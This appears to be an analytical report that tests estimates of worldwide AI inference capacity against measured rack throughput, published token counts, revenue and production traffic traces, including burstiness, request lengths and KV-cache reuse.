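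The InferenceX results for this model don't include a test of that size. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports runs with up to 4,096 requests, in which throughput levelled off at about 12,600 tokens a second per chip, with users receiving between 23 and 36 tokens a second. InferenceX counts input and output tokens together, and only one in nine is an output token. At that rate, a full rack would produce about 100,000 output tokens a second, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure.

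The tested system did not use speculative decoding, which might have raised the output to between 160,000 and 200,000, still at most half of 400,000. Epoch AI acknowledges that the largest runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, and the software has been improving. Even so, 400,000 seems closer to what a well-tuned rack might eventually produce than to what racks were producing in spring 2026.

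Part of the gap comes from communication between chips, which the formula leaves out. SemiAnalysis ran the same test on B200 chips, which have similar specifications but sit in servers of eight. The formula would give them almost the same maximum per chip, but they peaked at 4,021 tokens a second, less than a third of the GB200's rate. A mixture-of-experts model sends tokens between chips about 120 times in every pass. In the NVL72 rack this traffic stays on fast links, but a B200 system that spreads the model over more than eight chips has to send it over a network that SemiAnalysis says is about 36 times slower.

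### What speed costs

Erdil's model does include communication. It addresses a different question, which is how quickly one user can receive tokens and what the provider pays for that speed. For a replica on N chips,

time per token = network and start-up time + max(bytes read ÷ (N × memory bandwidth), operations ÷ (N × arithmetic speed))

The network time is outside the maximum because Erdil assumes that chips must wait for each other's results before they can continue. Adding chips shortens the memory and arithmetic time, but each exchange of results takes longer because it involves more chips, with the time growing roughly in proportion to √N.

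One H100 would need 42 ms to read the 140 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3 70B at 16-bit precision (ignoring that they don't fit on one chip), so a user would get about 24 tokens a second. In the simplest version of the performance model, speed peaks at 26 chips, which cut the reading time to 1.6 ms and add 2.6 ms of network time, for 234 tokens a second. With 100 chips, reading takes 0.4 ms but the network takes 5.8 ms, and the speed falls to about 160 tokens a second.

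The maximum speed of a conventional model falls with the square root of its number of weights. It rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth shortens the time per token by about 20%. The square-root rule fits published data on Google's PaLM models well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights needed at least 4, 13 and 32 ms per token, and scaling up from the smallest gives 11 and 33 ms for the larger two. Erdil cautions that the performance model behind these rules omits several effects that probably cancel out, so the close match is partly luck.

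Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of the same work, notes that the delay in starting each exchange between chips usually matters more than the amount of data sent. Bandwidth between chips becomes the larger constraint only at batches of around 500 requests per chip, and 10,000 requests on a 72-chip rack is about 139 per chip.

The model also provides a check on the 5 ms that Epoch AI fitted to each step. Erdil's figures for H100 servers imply that one exchange among 72 chips takes about 20 microseconds, including the time to start the computation. With four exchanges in each of Kimi's 61 layers, the total is about 4.8 ms. The close agreement is partly coincidence, because the hardware and the way of dividing Kimi among the chips both differ, but it suggests that a fixed delay of a few milliseconds is realistic.

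Measured throughput per chip falls steeply as each user is served faster. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X*, each GB200 chip processed 13,143 tokens a second when users received 50 tokens a second each, 6,866 at 74 and 1,548 at 99. Nearly doubling the speed for each user cut throughput by a factor of more than eight and raised the hardware cost per million tokens from 4 cents to 33. A forecast that assumes 35 tokens a second per user is therefore of little use for a service that promises 100.

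### From one rack to the world

Epoch AI's totals cover all of the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Dividing each total by 35 tokens a second per reply gives the number of replies the chips could write at once, or simultaneous streams.

| Tokens per request (input and output) | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Simultaneous streams | Streams per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
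| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

Output drops so steeply because attention arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt 16 times as long needs 16 times the weight arithmetic but 256 times the attention arithmetic, and the 40-fold fall in output lies between the two. Longer prompts also use up the arithmetic capacity with fewer requests. Epoch AI puts this crossover at 130 requests for 25,000-token prompts, compared with 869 for 8,000-token prompts.

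A stream is one reply in progress, so one user can have none or several at a time. Someone chatting uses one stream for about half a minute per reply and none while reading it. A programmer's coding agent may keep several going for hours.

The 20 billion includes 10.8 billion from the GB200 racks, at 400,000 each, which leaves about 440,000 for each GB300 rack. That is only 10% more than a GB200 rack, although the GB300 has a 50% advantage in 4-bit arithmetic. These figures are too coarsely rounded to make the 10% reliable, but it agrees with measurements. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72* reports that the GB300 processed 5% to 11% more tokens per chip at the same speed for each user. The two racks have the same memory bandwidth.

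If each of the 48,000 racks produced the 100,000 tokens a second that the SemiAnalysis test implies, the world total for short requests would be about 5 billion tokens a second, or 140 million streams. Speculative decoding might raise that to 8 to 10 billion.

### What the totals assume

All of these figures are for one model, Kimi K2.6, and the most heavily used models are closed. Epoch AI's comparison of prices suggests that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, so the same chips would produce fewer tokens running GPT-5.5. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) uses the newer Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models.

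Correcting for model size alone would not be enough. vLLM (2026) reports tests of GB300 chips on agent traffic in which 90% of users received at least 50 tokens a second. Counting cached tokens, each chip processed 83,000 tokens a second with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 11,800 with Kimi K3, a sevenfold difference between models whose total weights differ by a factor of 1.75. Architecture and the maturity of the software evidently matter more than the number of weights.

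Output also depends on the number format. Epoch AI assumes 4-bit integer weights but uses the chips' speed for 4-bit floating-point numbers. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, a B200 peaked at about 3,900 tokens a second with the floating-point version of the model and 1,800 with the integer version. A provider that used the integer format would produce about half of the output that Epoch AI estimates.

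Another simplification is that all requests have the same length. Suppose half the prompts have 1,000 tokens and half have 15,000. The average is still 8,000, but prefill arithmetic per request rises by about 25% because attention costs grow with the square of the length. Mixing long and short requests in a batch also slows decoding. In a GB300 test described by Quilici and colleagues, it added 9.8 ms to each decode step. Attention accounted for 8.4 ms of that, because the whole batch had to wait for its longest requests. The median prompt in the test had 88,000 tokens, and 1% had more than 675,000.

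The totals also assume that every rack is always full. To produce 400,000 tokens a second, a rack needs 400 new requests every second, of 1,000 output tokens each. If demand in the busiest hour is twice the average, a fleet just large enough to meet it produces only half its maximum over the day. Some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were also not yet running.

### When most of the prompt is already in memory

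The remaining simplification pushes the estimate the other way. Epoch AI treats each request as a single question with a fresh prompt, and the InferenceX runs used for the calibration had prefix caching turned off. But vLLM found that more than 96% of the input in its agent traffic could come from the cache.

If 90% of the 8,000 input tokens are cached, prefill arithmetic falls from 1 ms to 0.1 ms and total arithmetic per request falls from 1.5 ms to 0.6 ms. The ceiling rises 2.5-fold, from 667,000 to 1.67 million tokens a second. This gain is an upper limit, because decode still has to read the KV cache for every output token. The rack would now need about 8,700 requests in progress to reach its ceiling, instead of 869. If decode arithmetic took 0.3 ms instead of 0.5 ms, total arithmetic would take 0.4 ms per request and memory 0.5 ms, so memory would set the limit at any batch size.

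The fitted efficiencies make memory even more of a constraint. Without speculative decoding, each request's arithmetic takes 2.3 ms before caching. Its memory reads take 1.7 ms with or without caching, so caching raises the ceiling only about 1.4-fold. Speculative decoding cuts the reads by two-thirds and restores the full 2.5-fold gain, so the two together raise the ceiling more than either does alone.

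The effect is much larger for long prompts. Epoch AI's 500 million tokens a second is about 10,000 per rack, limited almost entirely by prefill arithmetic. With 96% of a 128,000-token prompt cached, most of that arithmetic disappears. The fitted formula then gives about 28,000 tokens a second per rack without speculative decoding and 84,000 with it, if each user still gets 35 a second. That would raise the number of streams from 14 million to between 40 and 110 million. The caches also have to be stored. At 35 kilobytes per token, the memory left over on a GB200 rack holds about 2,900 conversations of 128,000 tokens, including those that are idle while an agent waits for a test to finish.

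The vLLM measurements include multi-turn traffic and caching, so they allow a rough check. Sixteen GB300 chips served 48 agent sessions at once with Kimi K3, or three per chip. Twelve chips served 256 sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or 21 per chip. If all 3.4 million chips did as well, they could support about 10 million sessions with the larger model and 73 million with the smaller. Sessions are not quite the same as streams, because a session may be waiting for a tool or running several requests at once. GB200 chips also have less memory than GB300s. But for agents, tens of millions is a more realistic order of magnitude than the short-prompt estimate of hundreds of millions.

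## How many tokens people ask for

Whether the world's chips can produce enough tokens depends on token demand, which is the number of tokens users would buy at a given price, from a given model, at a given speed. OpenAI's prices vary by model and speed, and its *Fast mode for API Customers* also lists different prices for input, cached input and output, and for short and long contexts. Fast mode runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. A customer with a fixed budget could then buy five times as many Luna tokens, while a customer with a fixed amount of work would buy the same number for a fifth of the price.

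Companies publish something else, which is how many tokens their machines processed, whatever the price, model or speed.

### The published counts

Google gives the fullest figures. In *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), its chief executive said its products handled over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in total, which is the 1.2 billion a second that Epoch AI used. About a quarter of these, 19 billion a minute, appear to have come through Google's model APIs, which let developers and companies send requests from their own software. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that API traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October. If traffic from Google's other products grew at the same rate, which Google has not said, the total would now be about 2 billion a second.

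OpenAI said in March 2026 that its APIs processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute. That figure doesn't cover ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users at the time.

Microsoft's disclosures are harder to use. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology companies' earnings, noted that Microsoft expected more than 250 customers to process over a trillion tokens each in a year. That implies total traffic of at least 8 million tokens a second, but the real figure could be far higher. Google reported nearly 500 such customers in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). The same calculation gives 16 million tokens a second for Google, whose APIs were processing about 370 million. In October, Microsoft described its growth in terms of credits, a billing unit. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that credit use by agent features on GitHub, Microsoft's site for programmers,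 had more than doubled in a quarter.

| Company and date | Published figure | Tokens a second | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 1.2 billion | All products, including search summaries |
| Google, October 2026 | nearly 32 billion a minute | 530 million | Model APIs only |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | over 15 billion a minute | 250 million | APIs only |
| Microsoft, reported early 2026 | over 250 customers above 1 trillion a year | at least 8 million | Largest customers only |

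Token counts are comparable only when they cover the same kinds of use. In October 2025, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* compared OpenAI's 6 billion API tokens a minute with Google's 1.3 quadrillion a month for all its products. Despite the headline, Google's figure was five times as large in the same units, but it included everyone who uses Google Search, while OpenAI's covered only developers. Google's APIs were processing 7 billion tokens a minute that quarter, so the two companies' API businesses handled about the same volume.

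OpenRouter publishes token counts for each model, so it is the best public source on which models people use, but its volume is small. Its listing for GPT-6.1 Sol Pro showed 50.1 billion tokens, which Google's APIs now process in under two minutes.

### Why a token counted is not a token demanded

Much of Google's total comes from requests that nobody consciously made. AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, who might not miss them if they disappeared and would probably not pay for them. Many of these tokens may also come from small models. Company policy also affects which models people use. Rijo reports that since 9 October free users of the Gemini app have had only Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models they could use before. Those who stayed now add to the count for a small model, even if they would have chosen a larger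 one.

Caching distorts published token totals more than anything else. A coding agent sends its whole history to the model at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 500 tokens written by the model and 500 returned by a tool. Over 50 steps, the model receives 1,725,000 input tokens and writes 25,000. The conversation contains 60,000 tokens, so a simple count of tokens processed is 29 times the length of the text. Doubling the steps to 100 raises the count to about 6 million, or 3.4 times as many. The published totals do not separate cached tokens from fresh ones, although cached tokens need hardly any prefill.

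The size of a token can also change. According to Anthropic's pricing page, as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the tokenizer for Claude 4.7 and later (the software that splits text into tokens) produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. A customer who switches from an older Claude model therefore appears to use about 30% more tokens, even if they send the same text as before.

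Models also write tokens that users never read. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-6.1 Sol, but OpenRouter notes that it uses far more reasoning tokens for each answer, so a typical request costs several times as much.

The counts also leave out demand that companies could not serve, and Pichai said in July that Google was still short of supply.

### From total tokens to output tokens

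To compare these counts with the serving capacity estimated earlier, a forecaster has to work out how many of the tokens were output. If each request has R input tokens for every output token, the number of output tokens is the total divided by R + 1. For Google, R = 8 gives the 130 million output tokens a second mentioned earlier.

Epoch AI uses the technology newsletter Exponential View's estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for the whole industry. That is about 5 billion tokens a second, or four times Google's traffic.

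| Input tokens per 1,000 output | Google's output tokens/s | All providers' output tokens/s | Epoch AI's capacity estimate | Share of capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 130 million | 560 million | 20 billion | 3% |
| 25,000 | 46 million | 190 million | 6 billion | 3% |
| 128,000 | 9 million | 39 million | 500 million | 8% |

The assumed ratio of input to output tokens changes the output people receive 14-fold, but the share of capacity used only rises from 3% to 8%, because long prompts also reduce the output chips can produce. The error comes from using different ratios for demand and capacity. Epoch AI concluded that the chips could serve all 5 billion tokens "at least in our short- and medium-context settings". It seems to have compared total tokens with output capacity, since 5 billion is below the short- and medium-context capacities (20 billion and 6 billion) but ten times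 the long-context capacity (500 million). With long prompts, though, only 39 million of the 5 billion would be output, so the chips could serve those requests too.

These shares seem too low for a company that is short of supply. They are low partly because the figures in the capacity column are too high, since measured racks produced about a quarter of the assumed output, and partly because many of those chips were training models instead of serving users.

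Google's output depends more on the ratio of input to output tokens in Search than on the ratio in its APIs. If API requests had 25 input tokens per output token, as agents' requests often do, and everything else stayed at 8, Google's output would fall only from 130 million to 110 million tokens a second. If everything outside the APIs had just 2 input tokens per output token, the output would be about 300 million tokens a second. Google hasn't published either ratio.

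### Checking against revenue

Anthropic publishes no token total, but it reported revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that came from customers who pay by the token, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, so dividing the revenue by a price per token gives a rough count. AllMind lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens and $0.25 per million tokens read from the cache. Those prices date from September, so they only illustrate the method.

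| Typical request, with 1,000 output tokens | Cost | Average price per million tokens | Total tokens/s | Output tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 input, none cached | 13 cents | $14.40 | 72 million | 8 million |
| 25,000 input, 80% cached | 10.5 cents | $4.04 | 260 million | 10 million |
| 128,000 input, 96% cached | 13 cents | $1.02 | 1 billion | 8 million |

Total tokens vary 14-fold while output barely changes, because the extra input in longer requests is mostly cached and so costs very little. Revenue is therefore a better guide to output than to total tokens. The output figures are closer than they should be because the table assumes more caching for longer prompts. With 96% of a 25,000-token prompt cached, output would be 16 million tokens a second.

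The price of the model matters more. Claude Sonnet 5 costs a fifth as much as Fable 5.1 for both input and output. If all the revenue had come from Sonnet, and its cache reads also cost a fifth as much, Anthropic's output would have been 40 to 50 million tokens a second in the first two cases. Subscribers who use more tokens than their monthly fee would buy at list prices would raise that figure further.

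### Thirty million software engineers

Epoch AI also built an estimate from the bottom up, starting with the people who use AI most intensively. There were about 30 million software engineers worldwide in 2025, and 47% of developers in that year's Stack Overflow survey used AI every day. That gives 14.1 million daily users.

Epoch AI had two clues to how many tokens an engineer uses. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which is 23.5 million per person per day. At 25 input tokens for each output token, about 0.9 million of those are output, which Epoch AI rounds to 1 million. The second clue was a report that Apple lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. If the ratio is the same and the cache rate is 80%, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

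| Output tokens per engineer per day | Basis | Total per day | Total per second | Agents running at once in an 8-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Meta's average | 14 trillion | 160 million | 1 |
| 5 million | Apple's limit, Opus 4.7 | 71 trillion | 820 million | 5 |
| 25 million | Apple's limit, Kimi K2.6 | 350 trillion | 4.1 billion | 25 |

The last column assumes that each agent writes 35 tokens a second without stopping.

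Epoch AI's published range is 10 to 350 trillion tokens a day, or 200 million to 4 billion a second. The upper ends match the recalculation. The lower ends are inconsistent, since 10 trillion a day is about 116 million a second, but both look like roundings of the same result, 14 trillion a day or 163 million a second.

This estimate depends most on tokens per engineer, which has a 25-fold range. Estimates of the number of engineers run from 20 to 50 million, which changes the total 2.5-fold. If every engineer used AI daily, the total would roughly double. The 47% share of engineers who use AI daily comes from a mid-2025 survey, so the true share is probably well above that by now.

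The upper end is hard to believe as an estimate of demand at today's prices. Apple's $300 is a limit for some engineers, so it is weak evidence of what a typical one spends. If 14.1 million people spent that much every day, the bill would be $1.5 trillion a year, about 47 times Anthropic's revenue at its first-half rate. Even the low end would cost about $310 billion a year at Opus 4.7's prices, or $62 billion at Kimi K2.6's. Anthropic's revenue is also evidence against the upper end. If all of it had come from Sonnet at list price, with 96% of each 25,000-token prompt cached, it would have paid for about 80 million output tokens a second, half of the low end.

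So the range better describes what engineers might use if the habits of a few rich technology companies spread, and those habits change quickly. Pichai said that Google's internal developer tools went from processing half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than 3 trillion in May. The May volume is enough for about 128,000 people at Meta's average, and growth this fast makes any figure for tokens per engineer out of date within months.

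The ratio of input to output tokens also weakens Epoch AI's warning that the world's Blackwell chips would struggle to meet this demand if prompts averaged 128,000 tokens. The chips could produce only 500 million output tokens a second with prompts that long, but the demand figures assume 25,000-token prompts. With 128,000-token prompts, only about 180,000 of Meta's 23.5 million tokens a day would be output, and 14.1 million engineers at that rate would need about 30 million output tokens a second, well within the chips' capacity. Apple's $300 would also buy fewer requests, because each would cost more.

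### Starting from the work

Current usage is a poor guide to a future in which AI does a large share of the world's work. For that case, forecasters can start from the work itself:

tokens per day = workdays of labour that AI does each day × tokens per workday

The forecaster chooses the first input as a scenario. The second is an empirical quantity, and there is little evidence for it. SemiAnalysis has published examples of analysts' work that it did with Claude Opus 4.7, such as building financial models and charts. On a rough reading, work that would take a person eight hours cost $7 to $30 in tokens. At SemiAnalysis's reported average price of about $1 per million tokens, that is 7 to 30 million tokens, nearly all of them input. After seeing these examples, one forecaster cut an estimate of about 140 million tokens per workday to about 10 million.

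Even this range depends on an assumed mix of tokens. Epoch AI's assumptions for the same model imply an average price of about $2.30 per million tokens, at which $7 to $30 buys only 3 to 13 million.

Longer tasks could need far more tokens. In the earlier example of an agent that rereads its history, a 50-step task processes 1.75 million tokens. If that is an hour's work, eight separate one-hour tasks process 14 million tokens. A single eight-hour task of 400 steps processes 84 million, because the history keeps growing, although the model writes 200,000 tokens in both cases. Agents that summarise their history as they go would process an amount in between. If reviewers accept only half of an agent's attempts, each accepted piece of work takes twice as many tokens, plus any used for checking.

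At 15 million tokens per workday and 25 input tokens for each output token, doing a full day's work for each of the world's 30 million software engineers would take about 200 million output tokens a second. That is close to the low end of Epoch AI's range, but the match is weaker support for the estimate than it seems. By the same measure, Meta's 23.5 million tokens per employee per day would equal about a workday and a half, and AI was probably not already doing that much for the average Meta employee. More likely, many of the tokens employees use produce no work that anyone keeps, or programming takes more tokens than analysis.

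A billion workers' worth of labour would take about 6.7 billion output tokens a second, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all Blackwell chips at that request length. With 7 million tokens per workday it would take 3.1 billion, and with 100 million it would take 45 billion.

Better software could also lower the figure without changing the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a problem-solving benchmark, OpenAI found that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning and managing its context better raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens by a factor of six. A saving that large on one benchmark may not carry over to ordinary work, but if it did, the 6.7 billion would fall to 1.1 billion.

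## When requests arrive and how long they are

A demand estimate in tokens per day leaves out when requests arrive and how long each one is. Planners often assume that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, known as Poisson arrivals, and that the length of each request is a random draw from one fixed distribution. Many queueing formulas rely on the Poisson assumption. Production records from 2025 and 2026 show that some services fit these assumptions much more closely than others.

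### Bursts, and who causes them

Poisson arrivals have a coefficient of variation (CV) of 1, meaning the standard deviation of the gaps between requests equals the average gap. If requests average 50 a second, more than 64 arrive in about 2% of seconds with Poisson arrivals and in roughly 15% of seconds with a CV of 2, so a fleet with 30% spare capacity falls behind far more often in the second case.

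*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud over four months. In 20-minute windows, requests to the general-purpose language models were often burstier than Poisson arrivals, and no single distribution best described the gaps between requests for every model. A gamma distribution suited the largest model and a Weibull distribution the middle one. For the smallest, even the exponential distribution that Poisson arrivals imply could fit well. Burstiness also changed from day to day, with traffic to the largest model bursty on Monday and Tuesday but calm on Thursday and Friday.

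The average request rate also varied over the day, peaking in the afternoon and falling steeply in the early morning, with especially large swings for a code-completion model.

A few customers caused much of this. Of the 2,412 clients that used the smallest general-purpose model, 29 sent 90% of the requests. (A client can be a whole company's application.) Over two days, each large client's burstiness and request lengths stayed much the same while its volume rose and fell, so the burstiness and request lengths of the overall traffic depended on which clients were busiest. For example, a burst on Tuesday night coincided with a surge from one bursty client. Asking the largest customers about their plans may therefore help an operator more than a better statistical model would.

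Poisson arrivals were a good approximation for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The coefficient of variation (CV) of the times between its requests stayed near or below 1 for most of the day, although the average request rate still rose and fell. Its traffic was also less concentrated, with the ten largest of 25,913 clients sending half of the requests. About a tenth of the requests belonged to multi-turn conversations, where each new message typically came about 100 seconds after the previous one.

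Shortening every gap in a recorded trace to represent future growth also shortens the time people take to read and type. Xiang and colleagues found that scaling the DeepSeek-R1 conversations this way made the traffic far burstier than the original, while keeping each user's pauses and starting more conversations made it slightly steadier.

### Request lengths

For Alibaba's general-purpose models, input lengths fitted a log-normal distribution with a heavier Pareto tail, so a small share of prompts was extremely long. Most output lengths fitted an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, the number of tokens already generated doesn't help predict how many remain, so it is hard to tell when a request will free a replica's memory.

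Length distributions change during the day, however. Xiang and colleagues compared three periods of the same day and found that average input length varied by a factor of up to 1.63 and average output length by up to 1.46, depending on the model. Input and output lengths also changed independently. Between midnight and the afternoon, the average prompt to the mid-sized model grew by 13% while the average reply shrank by 18%. This meant 38% more input per output token, which shifts work from decode to prefill.

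### Twelve replicas or twenty-five

Xiang and colleagues also measured how much a simplified description of traffic can mislead a planner. They took ten minutes of real traffic to Alibaba's largest general-purpose model, a total of 30,000 requests at an average of 50 a second. The task was to find how many replicas of a smaller model, each running on two Nvidia A100 chips, were needed to serve this traffic within a latency target.

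They generated artificial traffic in two ways. The naive method sampled arrivals and lengths from the traffic as a whole, so that the overall statistics matched. Their own tool, ServeGen, generated each client's requests separately and then merged them. They ran both kinds of traffic on a single replica, raised the rate until P99 delays exceeded the target, and calculated how many replicas 50 requests a second would need. Replaying the real traffic then revealed how many it did need. This is the result for a P99 limit of 2.25 seconds on the first token and 0.5 seconds between later ones:

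| Basis of the estimate | Replicas | Requests per second on each |
|---|---|---|
| Naive traffic | 12 | 4.2 |
| Traffic built client by client | 25 | 2.0 |
| Real traffic | about 24 | 2.1 |

The naive estimate was half of what the service needed. Its averages were right, but its traffic varied too little over three-second windows, and it missed the link between the number of requests and their length. Suppose a service usually gets 40 requests a second of 1,000 tokens each, plus 10 of 6,000 tokens from one large client, for a total of 100,000 tokens a second. If that client starts sending 40 requests a second, the total rises to 280,000. A planner who knows only that requests rose by 60% would expect 160,000.

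The experiment covers ten minutes of traffic and one small model. ServeGen had an advantage because it used data from the real clients behind that traffic, which a company planning a new service doesn't have yet. But the naive method also used the traffic's real overall statistics, which is more information than a planner uses when combining Poisson arrivals with lengths from a public dataset, as many research papers do.

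### A year of traffic in three averages

Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, released a complete request log from an inference platform for April 2025 to April 2026. They call the platform CompanyX, but the released files carry the name Chutes. It runs well-known open models as well as models that its users upload. Over the year it handled 6.12 billion requests with 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.52 trillion output tokens, which gives these averages:

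input per request = 35.8 trillion ÷ 6.12 billion ≈ 5,850 tokens

output per request = 2.52 trillion ÷ 6.12 billion ≈ 410 tokens

requests per second = 6.12 billion ÷ 31.6 million seconds ≈ 190

The platform therefore processed about 1.2 million tokens a second. SemiAnalysis measured 12,600 tokens a second per GB200 chip for Kimi K2.5. At that rate, the platform would need 96 chips, or one and a third racks.

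A fleet of that size could not have run the service, because every active model needs at least one replica in memory, however few requests it gets. Requests went to 9,174 different models over the year, and more than 400 were active on the busiest days. Operators can recover some of the idle capacity by letting models that are busy at different times share chips.

The averages also hide a late decline in use. Daily requests rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and declined into early 2026, while token volume fell more sharply near the end. A forecaster who extrapolated from the summer would have bought too many chips. However, this is one modest platform with many competitors, so its decline is weak evidence about worldwide demand, which was growing fast by other measures.

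Median input stayed in the thousands of tokens, but median output fell from a few hundred to under 100. The average of 410 output tokens therefore probably overstates the decode work per request at the end of the year, although the median barely reflects the few very long replies that can make up most of the total.

Arrivals at most models were bursty at both low and high volumes, and busy periods tended to follow busy periods. Long bursts lengthen waits because a queue shrinks only when requests arrive more slowly than the fleet can serve them. If a fleet can serve 100 requests a second and 120 arrive for one second, 20 requests wait briefly. If 120 a second arrive for ten minutes, 12,000 requests pile up and the last one waits two minutes. But a long burst gives an operator more time to start extra replicas.

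In the last two months, when the platform logged prefix reuse, most requests had either almost all of their prompt in the cache or almost none of it. If average reuse is 50%, half of the requests might therefore need prefill for nearly all of a 5,850-token prompt, and these requests determine the P99 time to first token. A planner who assumed about 2,900 tokens of prefill for every request would underestimate it.

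About half of users' repeat requests to the same model came within a tenth of a second of the previous one, about 80% within 10 seconds, and 99% within 15 minutes. A tenth of a second is too fast for a person, so programs were probably sending those requests in parallel.

### Agents send long prompts in quick succession

Software now starts most requests in coding services. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers 761 million requests from GitHub Copilot's coding agent in the first week of June 2026. The agent initiated 87% of them as it read files, ran tests and acted on the results. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 11.7 million requests to a platform for general-purpose agents at the Chinese company Ant Group. In automatic loops, the median time between the start of one request and the start of the next was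 8.3 seconds.

An agent can't send its next request until it has the reply to its previous one, so these arrivals are not independent. When a service slows down, its agents send requests more slowly, so queues grow less than a formula that assumes independent arrivals would predict, though users' work still takes longer.

Prompts tend to grow over a session, meaning one user's continuing piece of work with an agent. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) followed a research agent at Microsoft through 17 million requests. The median prompt had 9,800 tokens on a session's first request, 41,000 by the eleventh and 68,000 by the thirtieth. A planner who tested only the opening requests would badly underestimate the load. Prompts also shrink at times, and 91% of sessions with more than one request had at least one reduction,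 whether sharp or slight. Some reductions occur because agents summarise their histories when they get too long, and others come from switching between models.

| Traffic | Typical input tokens | Typical output tokens | Input served from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot (Liu and colleagues) | 68,000 | 247, excluding reasoning | 90% within a turn, 55% when a new turn begins |
| Ant Group's agents (Zheng and colleagues) | 70,000 | 188 | 98% for the median request |
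| Microsoft's research agent (Arya and colleagues) | 9,800, rising to 68,000 | about 2% of all tokens | 80% |

A turn is everything an agent does in response to one user message. Copilot's cache worked well during a turn but much less well after a pause. When the user switched to another model, only 8% of the input came from the cache. The share was 27% for Microsoft's ordinary enterprise chat service, so a reuse rate measured on agents would be much too high for a chatbot.

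Some of these figures are what an operator achieved, and others are upper limits. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SMETRIC*, calculated that more than 80% of the input at two of Alibaba's coding-agent clusters was reusable, assuming a cache of unlimited size. A real cache would reuse less, and if reuse fell from 80% to 70%, the input left to prefill would increase by half.

Published totals also need checking. Liu and colleagues' abstract gives 95 trillion tokens for the Copilot sample, but their data summary gives 44.9 trillion prompt tokens. Multiplying 761 million requests by 68,000 tokens per request gives about 52 trillion, which is much closer to the lower figure.

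A small share of sessions generates most of the load. At Ant Group, the top 5% of sessions sent 56% of the requests, and at Alibaba the top 25% used more than 80% of the tokens. A test built from typical sessions would leave out most of the load.

### Sessions that wait

An agent's session often sits idle between requests while its KV cache takes up memory. Arya and colleagues found that the median gap between requests was about 8 to 10 seconds, but the longest 1% of gaps exceeded 20 minutes for the research agent and 93 minutes for chat. Pauses between turns made up only 7% of the research agent's gaps but 93% of its idle time.

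The research agent averaged 25 requests a second. But at the busiest moment 11,358 sessions were open, and keeping each session's whole KV cache from its first request to its last would have taken an estimated 502 terabytes, equal to all the fast memory of about 6,300 H100s. Arya and colleagues replayed the log to see how much memory they could save by deleting a session's cache after a period of inactivity.

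| Delete the cache after | Peak memory | The same at 35 kilobytes per token | Requests that must process the whole prompt again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 502 TB | 54 TB | 4.1% |
| One idle hour | 141 TB | 15 TB | 4.5% |
| 15 idle minutes | 97 TB | 10 TB | 5.2% |

The 4.1% in the top row consists only of the first request of each session, which has no earlier cache to use. A one-hour limit cuts memory 3.6-fold and raises the share of requests that start from scratch by less than half a percentage point. Shorter limits raise it further, to 6.7% at five minutes and 14.1% at one minute.

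The memory figures depend heavily on how much cache the model needs per token. Microsoft's models are confidential, so Arya and colleagues assumed the cache layout of the older Llama-2-70B, which needs 328 kilobytes per token. The third column uses Kimi K2.6's 35 kilobytes instead. At that size, the fast memory of about four GB200 racks could hold every open session, not counting the space needed for the model's weights.

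Requests rarely lose their cache, but those that do need far more prefill. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median request had 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new ones and 214 output tokens. If that request lost its cache, it would need as much prefill as 137 similar requests that kept theirs. Losing the cache in 1% of such requests would raise total prefill 2.4-fold.

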